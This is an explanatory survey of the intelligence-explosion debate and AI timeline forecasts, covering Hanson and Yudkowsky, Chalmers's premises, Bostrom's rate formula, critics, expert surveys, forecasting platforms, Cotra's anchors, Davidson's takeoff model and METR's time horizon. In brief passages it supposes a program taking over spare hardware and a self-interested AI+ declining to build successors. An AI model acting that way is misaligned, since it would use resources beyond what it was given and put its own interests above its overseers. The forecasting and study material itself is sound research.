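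This dispute rested on a disagreement about what intelligence consists of. Hanson thought it was mostly content, a huge number of separate facts and skills, so progress would come in small pieces that projects would trade. Yudkowsky thought a few insights into design mattered more, and that it would be hard for AIs of different designs to exchange parts of their minds.

In 2017 DeepMind gave AlphaGo Zero the rules of Go but no human games. After three days of playing itself, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky counted this as evidence for his side, and Hanson answered that Go is one narrow task. Large language models have a fairly simple and very general design, which gives some support to Yudkowsky's view. But they need enormous amounts of human content, and several companies have built models of similar ability, which gives some support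 to Hanson's.

How much a lead matters also depends on the shape of the growth curve. Suppose two projects follow the growth equation with $k = 1$ and a starting level of 1, and one is 0.1 units of time behind the other. If $r$ is 1, the leader is always about 10.5% ahead. If $r$ is 2, the leader is 20% ahead at time 0.5, twice as capable at time 0.9 and eleven times as capable at time 0.99. If $r$ is below 1, the percentage lead shrinks. Yudkowsky's scenario of a single winner therefore requires strong feedback as well as good ideas that don't leak to the other project in the meantime.

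### What anyone would have to measure

Neither side could refute the other, because both explained the same history after the fact. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) proposed that each side write down a return-on-investment curve, showing how much cognitive ability a given amount of cognitive work produces, and say which curves the historical record had already ruled out. His curves included returns on brain size, speed and population.

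Adding researchers and speeding them up can have very different effects. If $\lambda$ in Ord's model is 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers make progress only ten times as fast, because they duplicate some of each other's work. Researchers who think a hundred times faster make progress a hundred times as fast until they have to wait for experiments. Evidence about large research teams is therefore not enough to determine how quickly fast researchers would make progress.

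Chess, one of the records Yudkowsky discussed, shows that estimates of returns also depend heavily on the unit of measurement. Each doubling of computing power once added about 60 points to a program's Elo rating, the standard measure of chess strength. Measured in rating points, returns look poor, since exponentially more hardware produces only linear improvement. But 60 Elo points multiply the program's expected score relative to its opponent's by about 1.4, and on that measure strength grows as the square root of computing power. Both descriptions are correct, but the measure that matters for takeoff is how much an AI adds to AI research, and in 2013 nobody had useful data on that. Evidence from the human brain has the same problem, because evolution selected for surviving offspring, not research ability.

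### Chalmers, premise by premise

While Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about history, Chalmers set out the argument so that opponents had to say which part they rejected. His 2010 version has three premises, each with the qualification "absent defeaters":

1. There will be AI, before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. He would have been surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years but thought it more likely than not before 2100. In a piece for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci complained that Chalmers had refused in a talk to define any of the three terms. Chalmers's paper does define them, though its comparison with a mouse doesn't provide a unit for measuring intelligence.

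Chalmers had two arguments for premise 1. The first is that if the brain is a machine and people will be able to emulate it, the emulation will be an AI. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should manage it much faster. He measured intelligence by behaviour alone, which let him avoid the question of whether such a machine would really think. The evolutionary argument is weaker, since evolution may have needed enormous luck, and any species able to ask how likely intelligence was to evolve must descend from a lineage that had that luck.

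Premise 2 depends on what Chalmers called an extendible method, a way of making intelligence that people can easily improve to get more intelligence. Ordinary human reproduction is not extendible, because doing it better does not produce geniuses, and brain emulation is not extendible either. Programming, machine learning and artificial evolution probably are, so if one of them leads to AI, a better version of the same method should lead to AI+. Someone who rejects this must believe that humans are near a peak of possible intelligence, or that our ability to build minds stops at exactly our level.

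J. Storrs Hall adds in *Self-improving AI* (2007) that a species able to build its equal might still be incapable of unlimited self-improvement. This doesn't refute premise 2, which requires only one extension. Machine learning since 2010 also supports the premise, because engineers have repeatedly extended the same broad methods. But Chalmers's AI is only as intelligent as an average person, while AI+ has to surpass the most intelligent one, so getting from AI to AI+ may take more than one upgrade.

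Premise 3 repeats Good's step. If each generation can design a successor that is better by a fixed proportion, superintelligence follows after enough generations. If superintelligence means 100 times human intelligence, reaching it takes 49 generations with gains of 10%, or 12 with gains of 50%. Forty-nine generations take less than a year at one a week, but 49 years at one a year. The proportionality thesis therefore doesn't determine how quickly superintelligence would arrive. Chalmers got "soon" from the extra assumption that AI+ would run on hardware much faster than brains.

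Chalmers defended the thesis by comparing Turing with an average person. He suggested that the difference in their design ability is fairly small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person would have designed nothing important. The example shows that a small difference can matter a great deal at one moment, but not that it keeps mattering, since a second Turing born today would find the computer already invented. Chalmers also conceded that on a different scale, such as a logarithmic one, the thesis can fail for the same machines.

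He defined a defeater as anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Possible defeaters include war, a shortage of energy or money, a lack of desire to create such systems, and a deliberate ban. He kept the definition narrow because the conclusion would be trivially true if anything that prevented a singularity counted as a defeater.

Chalmers thought the most likely defeater was a lack of motivation, in people or in the machines. AI+ might see that building successors was not in its interest, and Good had worried about such a selfish machine. A ban seemed harder to achieve. When Chalmers discussed the idea at West Point, the American military academy, cadets and staff agreed that the United States would not block AI, because a foreign power might then get it first. A single AI+ that wanted successors could restart the process, unless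 other AI+ systems already existed to restrain it.

### Bostrom's fraction

Chalmers's argument left the speed open, and in *Superintelligence* (2014) Bostrom gave a formula for it:

$$\text{rate of improvement in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimization power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Optimization power is the amount of design effort going into the system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it lasted decades or centuries, moderate if it lasted months or years, and fast if it lasted days or less. He thought an explosive takeoff was more likely than a gradual one.

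If the system does all its own design work, optimization power equals its intelligence $I$, and the growth of $I$ depends on how recalcitrance changes as $I$ increases. In the table, $I$ and recalcitrance both start at 1.

| Recalcitrance | $dI/dt$ | $I$ at time 0.5 | At 0.9 | At 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Falls as $1/I$ | $I^2$ | 2 | 10 | Infinite since time 1 |
| Constant | $I$ | 1.65 | 2.46 | 148 |
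| Rises as $\sqrt{I}$ | $\sqrt{I}$ | 1.56 | 2.10 | 12.3 |
| Rises as $I$ | 1 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 6 |
| Rises as $I^2$ | $1/I$ | 1.41 | 1.67 | 3.3 |

If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, a system six times as intelligent improves no faster than it did at the start. If it rises faster than that, progress slows down even though the system keeps getting better at design.

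In general, if optimization power grows as $I^p$ and recalcitrance as $I^s$, the result is the growth equation again, with $r = p - s$. When $p$ is 1, progress is faster than exponential only if recalcitrance falls. But $p$ could be larger than 1, for instance if success attracts money that buys hardware, and then an explosion can happen even as the problem gets harder. An explosion does not always take $I$ to infinity by a finite date. If $p$ is 1 and recalcitrance falls to a lower limit and stays there, growth eventually becomes exponential and $I$ is finite at every date.

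The formula doesn't predict anything until somebody measures recalcitrance, which is hard to measure separately because people observe only progress and effort. The formula is mainly useful for making forecasters state their assumptions.

Early on, people supply nearly all the optimization power. Bostrom defined the crossover as the point beyond which the system's improvement comes mainly from its own actions. Below human level, the system's contribution is limited by the work it can't do. If it can do half the steps in a research project, it can at most double the pace, however fast it works, because people still have to do the other half. Once it can do nearly every step, that limit almost disappears, and its share of the work can grow very quickly. This is the best reason to expect the crossover near human level, as measured by the research test.

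How soon after reaching human level an AI contributes as much to its own improvement as human researchers do, the point called the crossover, depends on computing power. One human-level AI added to a team of a thousand researchers contributes about a thousandth of the effort. With enough hardware to run a thousand copies, it matches the team at once. If the hardware can run only ten copies at first, and capacity doubles every year, matching the team takes between six and seven years, even if the system becomes no more intelligent. If the project also benefits from the published work of 9,000 other researchers, the copies have to match all ten thousand, which takes about ten years. The crossover therefore comes later in Hanson's world of shared progress than in Yudkowsky's isolated project.

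Bostrom thought recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving a system, might be low near human level. Researchers might be missing a single component, and finding it would abruptly improve the system. There might be a lot of spare hardware by then, which a good program could take over. And a machine that learned to read might quickly absorb everything in the world's libraries.

The last of these gains came early and has already been used, because developers trained language models on much of the public web long before the models could do much research. Spare hardware remains a serious possibility in one form, because the chips that train a large model can afterwards run a great many copies of it.

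### Are ideas too hard to find?

The philosopher David Thorstad gave the fullest reply to Chalmers and Bostrom in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He objects mainly to the assumption that machine intelligence would grow at an accelerating rate through many rounds of improvement. He argues that such growth would be extraordinary, so the claim needs strong evidence, and that its defenders have offered mostly analogies and plausible stories.

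One of his reasons is that good ideas become harder to find. Doubling the density of computer chips took about eighteen times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. That increase was spread over about twenty doublings, so each needed only about 15% more researchers than the one before. If AI did the research, and every doubling of computing power let people run twice as many copies, the workforce would grow much faster than the difficulty. Diminishing returns would rule out an explosion only if they were steep enough, which has to be measured.

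Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the inputs that produce it. In chess, Go and weather forecasting, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved roughly linearly. This difference depends partly on the choice of scale, as the Elo example shows. The objection is stronger against Yudkowsky's scenario of one large mind than against that of a growing AI workforce, since the number of copies rises with the hardware even if no copy gets any better.

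Bottlenecks, such as the wait for experimental results that More pointed out in 1998, affect both. If a tenth of research time is unavoidable waiting, then even infinitely fast thinking speeds research up only tenfold. Researchers who think this fast might choose better experiments or replace some with simulations, but they could not remove all the waiting. This is a strong objection to an explosion without limit and to Yudkowsky's takeoff in hours. It is weaker against Chalmers, who allowed decades, because even a tenfold speed-up, if it lasted, would fit a century of progress into ten years.

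The computer scientist Toby Walsh expects very capable machines but doubts that they will lead to runaway self-improvement. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), he argues that doing a task well is different from improving the ability to do tasks. A program can learn to play superb chess without getting any better at learning. That was a fair description of most AI at the time, and it explains why passing one test of human-level AI doesn't show that a machine would pass the others. His argument doesn't apply to a machine that passes the research test, because improving learning methods is what AI researchers do.

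Walsh also points to problems that stay hard however fast computers become. If solving a problem with $n$ parts takes $2^n$ steps, a computer a million times faster can handle only about 20 more parts. If designing a better mind is such a problem, self-improvement soon stalls. But a design rarely has to be the best possible. Evolution and human engineers both succeed with good enough designs, and nobody has shown that finding one is exponentially hard.

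François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, raises a more basic objection about what "intelligence" means. In *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), he argues that a mind is always adapted to a situation. A human brain in an octopus's body, for example, would probably not survive for long. He also argues that most of what people can do comes from language, tools and institutions that earlier people built, and that most people with exceptionally high test scores do nothing exceptional. On this view, a better brain by itself changes little. Chollet adds that science already feeds its results back into itself and has gained many more researchers and better instruments, yet its progress still looks roughly linear.

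Yudkowsky replied that chimpanzees can grow up in human culture without becoming scientists, so the brain must contribute a great deal. He is right, but this leaves open how much a better brain than ours would add in the same surroundings. Chollet's claim about science is hard to test because there is no agreed unit in which to plot scientific progress.

His claim about situations also allows for another kind of intelligence explosion. AI systems can use humanity's accumulated written culture, and copies of them can share tools and results. If ability belongs mostly to civilisations, a large enough population of machines could become one. The speed of its takeoff would depend on how fast machines, laboratories and factories could multiply together, so it would look more like the economic growth Hanson described than a single program rewriting itself overnight.

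## 2006 to 2026: surveys and forecasting platforms

Thorstad complained that defenders of the intelligence explosion offered analogies where they needed evidence. Another approach is to ask many people who work on AI what they expect. By January 2015, AI Impacts knew of twelve surveys on the timing of human-level AI.

The early surveys were small, and their results depended heavily on who was asked. In a 2006 poll at a conference marking fifty years since the Dartmouth meeting, 41% of respondents said computers would take more than fifty years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said they never would. In 2009 Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel questioned 21 people at a conference on AGI. People who think AGI is impossible rarely attend such conferences, and the respondents gave a median of 2040 for a 50% chance that a machine would pass the Turing test.

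In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Bostrom tried to get a wider sample by writing to four groups: participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI, participants in two AGI conferences, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most cited authors in the field. Of the 549 people they contacted, 170 replied. The AGI participants had the highest response rate, 65%, and made up 42% of the final sample. Their median date for human-level AI was 2040, compared with 2050 for the most cited authors.

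AI Impacts then began the longest-running series, which includes four surveys so far. The "50% year" in the table is the year by which respondents, taken together, gave the milestone a 50% chance of being reached.

| Survey | Respondents (response rate) | What machines must be able to do | 50% year | 50% year for automating all occupations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dartmouth, 2006 | Conference attendees | Simulate every aspect of human intelligence | After 2056 | – |
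| Baum and colleagues, 2009 | 21 | Pass the Turing test | 2040 | – |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011 | 35 | Match human intelligence | 2050 | – |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 (31%) | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 2040 | – |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 (21%) | Every task, better and more cheaply than workers (HLMI) | 2061 | 2136 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 (17%) | HLMI | 2060 | 2164 |
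| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 (15%) | HLMI | 2047 | 2116 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | 1,580 (10%) | HLMI | 2042 | 2098 |

AI Impacts published the latest round as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* in September 2026, more than 18 months after collecting the answers. It sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 replies and removed those from people it had invited by mistake. The Hungarian news site Portfolio gives the main results in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

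The forecasts of 2040 and 2042 were made twelve years apart and are nearly the same, but the later one is for a more capable machine, because HLMI is a much harder test than the one Müller and Bostrom used.

In the AI Impacts surveys, which kept the same definition throughout, the predicted wait fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in 2024. It was about 38 years in 2022, mainly because six years had passed; the predicted date had moved only from 2061 to 2060. The largest drop came between the summer of 2022 and the autumn of 2023, when ChatGPT was launched.

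### How the 50% year is calculated

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes the method used in the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The team wrote to researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues, using two venues for the 2022 survey and six for 2023. Each respondent to a timing question gave three points, such as the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI. The team fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's points and averaged the curves. The published year is where the average curve crosses 50%.

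That year can be far from the typical respondent's own answer, because people who expect HLMI soon can make it much earlier. Suppose one person sees a 50% chance of HLMI within 10 years and another sees a 50% chance within 90, and both have exponential curves, the simplest kind of gamma distribution. The midpoint of their dates is 50 years away, but the average curve reaches 50% after about 25 years, when the first person's probability is 82% and the second's is 18%.

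Small changes in the calculation also move the date a little. AI Impacts first reported the 2022 result as 2059 in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, but the later paper gives 2060.

Grace and colleagues also asked researchers how much of the progress needed for human-level performance in their own area had occurred since they started working in it. Projecting the 2023 answers forward at a constant rate gave a median of 19 years, fairly close to the 24 years from the direct question. The projection may overestimate the time remaining, since 60% of respondents said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the area, and only 17% said the first half.

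### What respondents expect after human level

Müller and Bostrom also asked how soon superintelligence would follow human-level machines. The median answers were a 10% chance within two years and a 75% chance within thirty. The 100 most cited authors gave lower estimates of 5% and 50%.

AI Impacts has divided this subject into three questions and asked each respondent one of them. The results below are from *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), in which just under 300 people answered each question.

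| Question | Median answer |
| --- | --- |
| Machines vastly better than humans at all professions | 10% within two years of HLMI, 60% within thirty |
| Technological progress dramatically faster, for example tenfold | 20% within two years, 80% within thirty |
| The argument that AI doing nearly all research could make progress over ten times faster within five years | "About even chance" of being broadly correct |

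On the third question, 29% of respondents thought the argument likely to be correct, 47% thought it unlikely and 24% chose the middle option.

At least half of respondents gave 10% or less to superintelligence within two years of human-level AI, and at least half gave 60% or more within thirty. Most therefore expected neither a takeoff in weeks nor a permanent halt at human level. That is close to Chalmers's "soon after", which meant decades. The thirty-year figure probably overstates the chance of superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, because AI Impacts counted machines that were "vastly cheaper" than people as well as vastly more capable ones. Ordinary progress in chips could make a human-level machine vastly cheaper without an intelligence explosion.

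Between 2016 and 2023, as researchers watched language models improve, their date for HLMI came 14 years closer, but their answers about what would follow it hardly changed. According to Grace and colleagues, the medians for these answers were the same in both years, except that the chance of vastly better machines within thirty years rose from 50% to 60%.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that in August 2025 experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) gave an 8–20% chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms.

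### Twenty-five interviews

Surveys record numbers but few of the reasons behind them. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other firms and nonprofits.

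Seventeen of them described much the same path, in which AI becomes very good at programming, then takes over parts of research under human direction, and finally runs whole research projects. They disagreed about how hard the last stage is. Fifteen distinguished carrying out research from having good ideas, and often expected the ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought checking ideas was the hard part, since a machine can generate any number of them but must recognise the few worth an experiment. One doctoral student argued that experts with decades of experience struggle to do this, and that models tend to learn what is typical of their data, whereas valuable ideas are exceptional.

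Only two interviewees clearly rejected the possibility of recursive self-improvement, but sixteen interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth. A shortage of compute came up in eleven and a shortage of data in five. Someone can accept that recursive self-improvement is possible and still doubt explosive growth, because the feedback loop may be too weak to produce it, as when $r$ is below 1 in the growth equation.

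The definition that the interviewers read out blurs this point. It describes an intelligence explosion as each generation of AI building the next "faster and better than the last time", leading to exponential growth. Exponential growth requires only $r = 1$, so a researcher who found that plausible might still reject the kind of explosion Good had in mind.

Staff at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. To explain the disagreement, company researchers pointed to what they had seen from the inside, including past objections that had turned out to be wrong. Academics recalled decades of failed promises, and one said that raising the subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Some interviewees added that believers tend to join the companies, and that the companies have investors to impress. The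 interviews can't settle which group is right. They are also a poor guide to how common each view is, because Field and colleagues chose the 182 people they invited partly by searching for researchers who had written about recursive self-improvement and partly through personal contacts.

### Two dates for almost the same milestone

The last column of the survey table shows the most serious problem with using these dates. AI Impacts asks some respondents when HLMI, which covers every *task*, will arrive, and others when machines will be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than workers. Occupations are made up of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Yet the date for occupations was later than the date for HLMI by 75 years in 2016, 104 in 2022, 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024.

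AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should not differ systematically in their opinions. Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap, but mention two differences between the questions. Respondents to the question about tasks had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before dating the automation of all occupations, the other group estimated dates for four particular ones (truck driver, surgeon, shop assistant and AI researcher) and named a job they expected to be among the last automated.

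Naming a last job could explain much of the difference between the earlier and later dates. "Every task" is abstract, and people may answer with a general impression of when AI will be very good. Someone who has just thought of a surgeon or a priest has a specific obstacle in mind. If so, the later dates come from people who took "every" more literally, and many of the earlier ones refer to something less than HLMI.

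The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, found the combination bizarre, because it would mean that machines could do everything better than people, including AI research, and that the world would then stay roughly normal for generations. It is even harder to believe that the last occupation would not be automated until 2116 if progress is likely to become ten times faster within thirty years of HLMI arriving in 2047. Different people answered different questions, so no respondent necessarily held all these views, but together the views do not describe a possible future very well.

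The form of the answer also affects the forecast. In the 2023 survey, half the respondents gave the year by which they expected HLMI to reach a given probability, and the others gave the probability of HLMI by a given year. The first group put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, and the second put it 34 years away. The headline date of 2047 combines both groups' answers.

### How the nearer forecasts did

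Some of the forecasts can already be checked. In 2016, respondents expected AI to write high-school essays as well as people by 2026, and ChatGPT was writing passable ones by the end of 2022. They expected AI to match the best entrants in the Putnam, an American mathematics competition for undergraduates, around 2050. In November 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, on which the best human score was 90.

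Researchers were too optimistic about robots doing physical work, which HLMI also requires. They expected a machine to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker by about 2022, but in 2023 researchers still expected this to happen sometime in the next ten years. They underestimated progress in language and mathematics, the abilities closest to the research test.

Respondents' forecasts for particular tasks also seem to have little connection with their forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast dates for individual tasks moved earlier by an average of one year, while the date for HLMI moved earlier by 13. Respondents in later rounds gave later dates for 15 of the 18 tasks in the 2016 survey, even though their date for HLMI was earlier.

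### Who answers

Only 15% of the people invited to the 2023 survey responded, so the respondents could be unusual. AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the method. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", every participant could claim $50, and 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Only about a tenth of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. A similar survey by another team had a response rate of 4%.

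AI Impacts' best check was to look separately at respondents who had hardly thought about those effects. Their median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or something similar was 5%, the same as for the whole group. This is good evidence that the 5% figure wasn't due to worried researchers, but the check doesn't test whether people who expect HLMI soon were more likely to reply.

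Two known gaps in the sample suggest that a complete sample would give a somewhat earlier date. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were less likely to respond and expected HLMI sooner. The leading AI companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its names, so their researchers are probably underrepresented. If the split that Field and colleagues found holds generally, including more of these researchers would make the date earlier, but it would also add people with a financial interest in the answer.

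### Do experts know more than anyone else?

In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, dating back to the 1950s. Over a third of the predicted dates fell 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts' dates were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from those of predictions that had already failed.

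The comparison of experts with non-experts was a mistake. In 2016, Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, noticed that the published data did not divide people into the two groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had misread a column recording how each person arrived at a prediction. A Breezy Scroll article about the 2023 survey still cites 2012 research, apparently this study, as evidence that experts predict AI no more accurately than the public. Even without the error, the study could not have shown this, because most of the predicted dates were still in the future. Armstrong and Sotala could compare how soon people expected AI, but not how often they were right.

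The finding that forecasts tend to place human-level AI 15 to 25 years away is still a useful warning. A date that close is exciting, but the forecaster may have retired before anyone can check the prediction. The waits of 24 and 18 years in the last two AI Impacts surveys fall inside that range. But the wait was 45 years in 2016, so respondents have not always answered "about twenty years", and the predicted date in this series has not kept moving later as the years pass.

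### The newest figures side by side

Unlike survey respondents, people on forecasting platforms can revise their answers and are scored once the outcomes are known. Grace and colleagues report that on Metaculus, which is open to anyone, the median date for general AI was 2039 in 2023 and 2031 in 2025. By late July 2026 the median was October 2032, from about 1,900 forecasters.

The Forecasting Research Institute polls a fixed panel of experts and a group of superforecasters. Its report on the spring 2026 round is *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

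| Source | What has to exist | Median date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI: one system that passes a text Turing test, does well on a language-reasoning test and a school mathematics exam, and learns an old video game quickly | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | General AI: one system that passes a two-hour Turing test with images and sound, assembles a complicated model car, and does well on broad tests of knowledge and programming | October 2032 |
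| AI Impacts, December 2024 | HLMI | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) |

The institute's dates need adjusting before they can be compared with the others, because they assume that AGI arrives by 2100. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree by then that AGI had arrived. A 50% chance by 2050 under that assumption therefore becomes roughly 40% overall, and the year with an even chance is later than 2050.

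Some of the spread comes from definitions. A system could assemble a model car and pass the other Metaculus tests without outperforming the best tenth of lawyers, accountants and physicists. But definitions can't explain the whole order of the table. HLMI has to do physical work and be cheaper than people. The institute requires neither, yet the date for HLMI is earlier.

Comparisons within a single study or platform give a better idea of how much each factor matters:

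| What changes | Comparison | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A harder list of tests | Metaculus's two questions, 2026 | 4 years |
| "Tasks" or "occupations" | AI Impacts, 2024 | 56 years |
| Naming a year or a probability | AI Impacts, 2023 | 17 years |
| First degree in Asia or North America | AI Impacts, 2016 | 44 years |
| Experts or superforecasters | Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | 3 years |

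Wording has the smallest effect on Metaculus, where the definitions are the most specific. The institute's groups were also close together when the target was precise. Asked when AI would complete software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, with an 80% success rate, the median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028, and the public 2037. Vague targets like "every task" leave much more room for the wording of the question to affect the answer. The forecasts for Metaculus's general AI and the institute's AGI are eighteen years apart, but AI Impacts got a gap of about that size just by changing the form of the answer, so the difference may reflect little real disagreement about technology.

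A program could pass a precise test without having the abilities that people care about. None of the four definitions in the table of newest figures is the research test, on which the intelligence explosion depends. AI Impacts comes closest with its question about automating the occupation of AI researcher, which was the question respondents skipped most often. AI researcher was the only one of the four occupations with an earlier forecast date in 2022 and 2023 than in 2016.

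In October 2026 the news site Cybernews asked 103 published AI researchers about recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that about 27 said AI could already do this, 23 said AGI already existed, and only 6 said superintelligence did. Most of those who thought AGI existed therefore didn't think superintelligence did.

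The poll is too small to represent the field, but it shows how far people can differ even when given the same definition. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Two-thirds of the respondents expected it within five years or thought it was already here, and 4% said it would never come. Just over half said reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough. At least 19 people must have held both majority views, so they either expected the breakthrough within five years or thought somebody had already made it.

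## 2020 to 2026: forecasts built on training compute and task length

Survey respondents don't have to explain how they reached a date, but in 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, published a forecast with every step written out so that readers could replace any number they doubted. *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* estimated when somebody could afford to train a program that matched a brain, whereas Moravec and Kurzweil had estimated when a computer could match one.

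She forecast transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. A program that could do most human jobs would qualify, so the target is close to human-level AI, but it is defined by economic effects rather than by passing a test.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Nobody knew how much computation the training would take. Cotra used six possible answers, which she called anchors, and gave each a probability.

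| Anchor | Training takes as much computation as | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lifetime | A brain performs while growing up, about $10^{24}$ operations | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network needs if it gets feedback within seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, with feedback after hours or days | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with feedback after weeks or years | 15% |
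| Genome | A network needs if it has about as many adjustable numbers as the genome has bytes | 10% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems have performed since the first neurons, about $10^{41}$ operations | 10% |

The last 10% went to the possibility that all six figures are too low.

The lifetime figure is $10^{15}$ operations per second, taken from Carlsmith's review, multiplied by a billion seconds, or about 32 years. That much computing cost roughly $10 million in 2020, so if the anchor were right, somebody should have been close to success already.

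The three neural-network anchors have most of the weight. For these, training compute is

$$C = F \times H \times D.$$

$F$ is the number of operations per second that the network uses. Cotra's central guess was $10^{16}$, ten times the brain estimate, because engineers might design less efficiently than evolution did. $D$ is the number of examples the network learns from, which she estimated from how existing networks improve with more data. $H$ is the horizon, the length of experience the network needs before it gets feedback on how well it did. A program that predicts the next word of a text gets feedback at once, but a manager may wait a year to learn whether a decision was good. If AI has to learn management that way, every example requires running the network for a year. Each step from a short to a medium to a long horizon multiplies the training compute by about a thousand.

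Cotra then estimated how much computation people could afford. She assumed that the largest training run would cost $1 billion by 2025 and that this budget would double every two years until it reached 1% of American GDP. A dollar bought about $10^{17}$ operations in 2020, and she expected that number to double every two and a half years. She also expected better algorithms to halve the required computation every two or three years. The table combines rounded versions of these assumptions, with a halving time of two and a half years for algorithms, and omits her limits on long-run gains.

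| Year | Largest budget | Operations per dollar | Gain from algorithms since 2020 | Equivalent operations with 2020 algorithms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | $1 billion | $4 \times 10^{17}$ | 4 times | $1.6 \times 10^{27}$ |
| 2035 | $32 billion | $6.4 \times 10^{18}$ | 64 times | $1.3 \times 10^{31}$ |
| 2045 | $440 billion | $10^{20}$ | 1,000 times | $5 \times 10^{34}$ |

At the pace of the first two rows, a thousandfold increase in the horizon delays the date by about eight years. The evolution anchor has still not been reached by 2045. Cotra weighted the anchors and got a median near 2050, and thought medians from 2040 to 2080 were defensible.

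In 2022 she moved her median to 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030. She had decided that a system able to automate AI research would be transformative enough, even if it couldn't yet do other jobs, and that short-horizon training might produce such a system. Language models had also become useful sooner than she had expected.

### Davidson's takeoff model

Cotra's calculation ends when transformative AI arrives. Her colleague Tom Davidson extended it past that point in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). He measured progress by the share of cognitive tasks AI could do, weighted by economic value, and defined takeoff as the rise from 20% to 100%.

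His best guess was that full automation would take about $10^{36}$ operations with the algorithms of the time, and that 20% automation would take about 10,000 times less. The takeoff lasts as long as developers take to cross this gap, which is four years if effective compute grows tenfold a year. In the model, growth speeds up over time because investors spend more once AI earns money and AI takes over part of the research on chips and algorithms.

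Davidson estimated a 50% chance that takeoff would last less than three years, with about a 25% chance of less than one year and 80% of less than ten. His median for full automation was in the early 2040s, and he expected superintelligence within about a year after that. The estimated length of takeoff depends heavily on the size of the gap, which nobody had measured. At tenfold growth a year, a 100-fold gap takes two years to cross and a 100-million-fold gap takes eight.

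Both models are now mainly of historical interest. Cotra's hardware and spending assumptions did very well. They imply a largest training run of $4 \times 10^{26}$ operations in 2025, and Epoch AI put xAI's Grok 4, released that July, at about $5 \times 10^{26}$. But in 2024 Epoch estimated that algorithmic progress had been halving the computation needed for a given result about every eight months. If that rate held from 2020 to 2025, the gain was about 180-fold, compared with 4-fold in the table. Grok 4's training run would then be equivalent to nearly $10^{29}$ operations using 2020 algorithms, a level the table doesn't reach until about 2030.

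Forecasters also no longer have to guess from the inputs alone. The anchors gave them no way to tell how close a particular program was to human level. By 2025, programs were doing parts of an AI researcher's job, and forecasters could measure how much of it they did.

### METR's time horizon

Cotra now works at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems and publishes the most widely used of these measurements. METR defines a system's time horizon as how long a skilled person takes to do a task that the system has a 50% chance of completing.

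1. METR collects tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can score automatically.
2. Skilled people do the tasks, and METR records how long they take.
3. The AI system attempts each task several times.
4. METR fits a curve showing how the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and reads off the length at which it crosses 50%.

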